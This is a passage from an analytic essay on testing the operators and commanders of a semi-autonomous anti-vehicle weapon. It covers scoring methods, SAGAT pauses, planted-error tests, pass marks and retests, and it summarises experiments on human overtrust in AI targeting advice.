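The score also depends on which vehicles the examiner chooses. If the weapon strikes one civilian vehicle in a hundred and the recordings show ordinary civilian traffic, a trainee who says "99 per cent sure it won't strike" every time will score about 0.01 while knowing only the average. Examiners should include plenty of doubtful vehicles and compare each trainee's score with the score from always quoting the average. They should also count unexpected strikes separately, because the Brier score penalises needless worry and false reassurance equally, even though needless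 worry delays an attack and false reassurance may kill a civilian.

### Deciding when not to launch

Commanders and legal advisers also have to recognise when they should not use the weapon. Examiners give them the same kinds of document as in training and ask whether they would launch, why, and what new fact would change their minds. The examiners write the model answers beforehand. The test must include some cases where a launch is appropriate, because otherwise a cautious officer could pass by refusing every launch.

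Articulate people can do well on such questions without much understanding. Examiners can catch this by setting pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In the first case, eight harvesters are working inside the boundary and nobody has tested the recogniser on harvesters. In the second, the same harvesters are two kilometres outside the boundary. An officer who refuses to use the weapon in both cases because the recogniser is untested on farm machinery has memorised the objection without understanding when it applies.

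### Pausing the simulation

The engineer Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests whether an operator knows what is going on during an attack. While the operator supervises a simulated attack, the examiner freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions from memory, and the examiner compares the answers with the simulator's records before restarting the simulation.

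For a version of the tank hunters that an operator can stop, the questions might be:

- Which vehicles have the munitions selected, and how many munitions are left?
- Is any selected vehicle of a kind that the testers never tried?
- If nobody intervenes, what will the next munition hit, and when?

These correspond to the three levels of situation awareness. The questions should vary between pauses, because operators soon learn which numbers to memorise.

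SAGAT is easier to score than an examiner's impression of an operator, and it doesn't depend on operators noticing their own ignorance. But knowing the situation is only part of the job, and an operator might know where every munition is and still send the stop command too late. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The technique is also of little use after the launch of an unsupervised weapon, when the commander has nothing to watch. The examiner could instead pause the planning and ask the commander what is inside the boundary.

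### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, the operator supervises what looks like a routine attack, but the examiner has hidden some failures in it. Real failures from the weapon's trials are best, since invented ones may be too obvious. The examiner records whether the operator notices each failure and how long the stop command takes. The examiner also counts the correct strikes the operator cancels, because otherwise an operator who stopped everything would get full marks.

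Tests, like training, should include some failures that give the operator no message. The West Point experiment could not test this kind of failure. Kahn and colleagues note that participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the study measured only mistakes that came from following bad advice.

Examiners who plant errors in a test should point out every one afterwards. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistake when they later worked without it. An operator who accepts a false label in a test and is never told it was false might repeat the mistake in a real attack.

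### Advice from a machine that knew nothing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, planted many errors in a robot's advice by making it random. Participants acted as drone operators for 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

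The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory. Their initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They also reversed the firing decision implied by their first answer in 61.9 per cent of cases. In the second experiment, 423 people did the task online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 67.3 per cent of cases and the firing decision in 66.7 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is below chance.

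Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but they couldn't have known that, because nobody told them how often they were right. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent. People who think they are close to guessing may reasonably defer to a partner who seems competent, and participants who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. The experiments therefore show what people do when they know neither their own error rate nor the machine's, whereas users of a weapon should know both before they launch it.

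The robot's agreement also misled participants. Those who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was random.

The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting. They acknowledge that it was not particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating the work with people such as soldiers and police officers. The participants also could not check what the robot said, because the answer was no longer in the picture when it spoke. An operator who can still see a harvester on the screen is better able to check.

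### Experiments with military participants

In the Australian experiments, some films had false labels of the kind that recognition software might produce, some had correct labels and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on the trainees' decisions, even in the blurred films, but only 27 people watched those, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The object the stranger was holding sometimes mattered far more. The researchers estimated that, for a stranger in military clothing with a false label, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the chance of a correct decision in the clear films from 94 to 32 per cent.

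*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study by senior researchers in Israel and the United States, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study.

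This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't measure how well someone understands the weapon, because officers who reject more recommendations will block some mistaken strikes even if they can't tell which ones are mistaken.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these changes were not errors. Still,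 the study suggests that examiners should sometimes give the same bad advice through a human colleague. An operator who accepts it from both the machine and the colleague may not have a problem specific to machines.

The results differ partly because the tasks differed in whether participants could check the advice. Participants deferred to it most often in the Holbrook experiments, where they could not check it. The Australian trainees could see the object, and the West Point analysis of wrong advice used only pictures that participants could check. An operator who catches every false label in sharp daylight footage may start to accept them when the picture is blurred, so examiners should use pictures as poor as those the munition's camera will send at night or in rain.

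### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. Suppose the commander expects the recogniser to wrongly select five civilian vehicles during an attack, with enough time for the operator to check each one. An operator who catches 80 per cent of these errors will let through an average of one strike, and one who catches 95 per cent will let through an average of 0.25. If one mistaken strike would be unacceptable, a pass mark of 80 per cent is too low.

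Short tests can't reliably separate an operator who catches 80 per cent of errors from one who catches 95 per cent. If the test contains ten planted errors and the pass mark is nine, the weaker operator still has a 38 per cent chance of passing. With 30 errors and a pass mark of 27, that chance falls to 12 per cent, while the stronger operator has a 94 per cent chance of passing.

Thirty errors are hard to hide, though. At a realistic error rate of one in a hundred, the test needs 3,000 vehicles, which would take ten hours at 12 seconds each. Raising the error rate shortens the test but keeps the operator unusually alert. Spreading the errors over several months of routine exercises would be better.

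An operator can get a high overall mark without knowing how to stop the munitions. Operators should therefore have to answer some items correctly to pass, including the stop command, what happens when the link fails, and which local vehicles the weapon has not been tested against. Marking also affects how operators work. If the fastest operator gets the highest mark, the others will learn to check less. Commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that evaluation criteria help determine whether soldiers treat judgement as a duty or as something that slows them down.

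### Examiners, retests and failures

The independent testers are best placed to run the test, because they have recordings that the trainees have never seen and know what the recogniser did with each vehicle. The manufacturer should not run it, because it wants its customers to find the weapon easy to use. Instructors want their students to pass, and a commander who needs an operator tonight has an even stronger reason to be lenient. The testers should report to somebody outside the unit, because most officers would be reluctant to fail a superior.

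A pass should apply only to a particular software version, sensor and type of terrain. For example, an operator who learned to watch for covered trailers on version 3 could make confident but wrong predictions about tippers on version 4. A retest can concentrate on the vehicles for which the testers found a change.

People who fail should be able to try again after more training, but with new recordings and a limit on attempts. The operator with a 12 per cent chance of passing the 30-error test would have about a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts, even without improving.

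Whether a failed test should bar someone from using the weapon is harder to decide. A unit under attack may have nobody else to operate it, and the alternative might be an artillery barrage that kills more civilians. Any test will also fail some competent people. But a commander who can't say what else might match the target profile can't carry out the duties of precaution, and a failed test records that the commander lacked this knowledge.

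Failing the test should by default bar a person from using the weapon, but only in the kinds of situation they misunderstood. A commander who can't predict how the weapon's recogniser treats farm vehicles might still be allowed to launch the weapon at ships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, if testers have approved that use and the commander has passed a test on it. An operator who fails could work beside one who has passed. If a senior officer waives the result in an emergency, the order should state the reason, the limits on the attack and when the waiver ends.

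### How a good score can mislead

Soldiers talk to each other about tests. If a test has 20 scenarios with two possible answers each, an operator who has heard 12 of the answers and guesses the other eight can expect a mark of 16, or 80 per cent. Examiners need a large stock of scenarios, and when they reuse one they should change a detail that changes the correct answer.

A test in a quiet room can also overstate how well people will perform in combat. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as their workload rose. Examiners can add radio traffic, a second task and a night without sleep, but fear for one's career is harder to simulate. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* points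 out that commanders who follow their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, whereas those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. An officer who freely overrules the software in an exercise might not do so when an inquiry could follow.

Individual tests miss failures that occur between people. Suppose an attack depends on the maintainer, operator, legal adviser and commander each getting one thing right, and each does so 95 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all four will be right only 81 per cent of the time. Each may also know their own part but fail to tell the others what they need to know. An examiner can test for this during an exercise by giving the maintainer a notice that the software has changed and seeing whether the commander postpones the attack.

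Methods for measuring a team's awareness are less settled. An older review by Salmon et al., *Situation awareness measurement*, concluded that no valid and reliable measure yet existed for operators in command-and-control settings. According to UC San Diego's reading list *Situational Awareness*, Endsley later compared two direct measures in a meta-analysis and argued for using SAGAT with teams. She invented SAGAT, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Meanwhile, the examiner can at least ask everyone the same questions during a pause and see where their answers differ.

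### From the test to combat

Nobody appears to have shown that people who do well on any of these tests cause fewer false engagements in combat. The participants in the experiments described here were students, online volunteers, cadets and serving personnel. They all made their decisions in surveys, games or simulations, and none of the studies tracked their decisions in a war.

Such a study would be difficult. Armies often don't learn that a distant strike hit a tractor instead of a military target, and if people who fail the test are barred from using the weapon, researchers will have none of their strikes to study. Researchers could still compare people who passed narrowly with those who passed easily, first by planting errors in exercises six months after the test, then by reviewing their real strikes. They would have to account for commanders possibly giving the hardest missions to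 the best operators.

Until someone does this, a failed test is probably more informative than a pass. An operator who can't predict the tank hunters' behaviour with plenty of time and a clear picture is unlikely to manage it under fire, but one who passes may still fail when tired, frightened and short of time.
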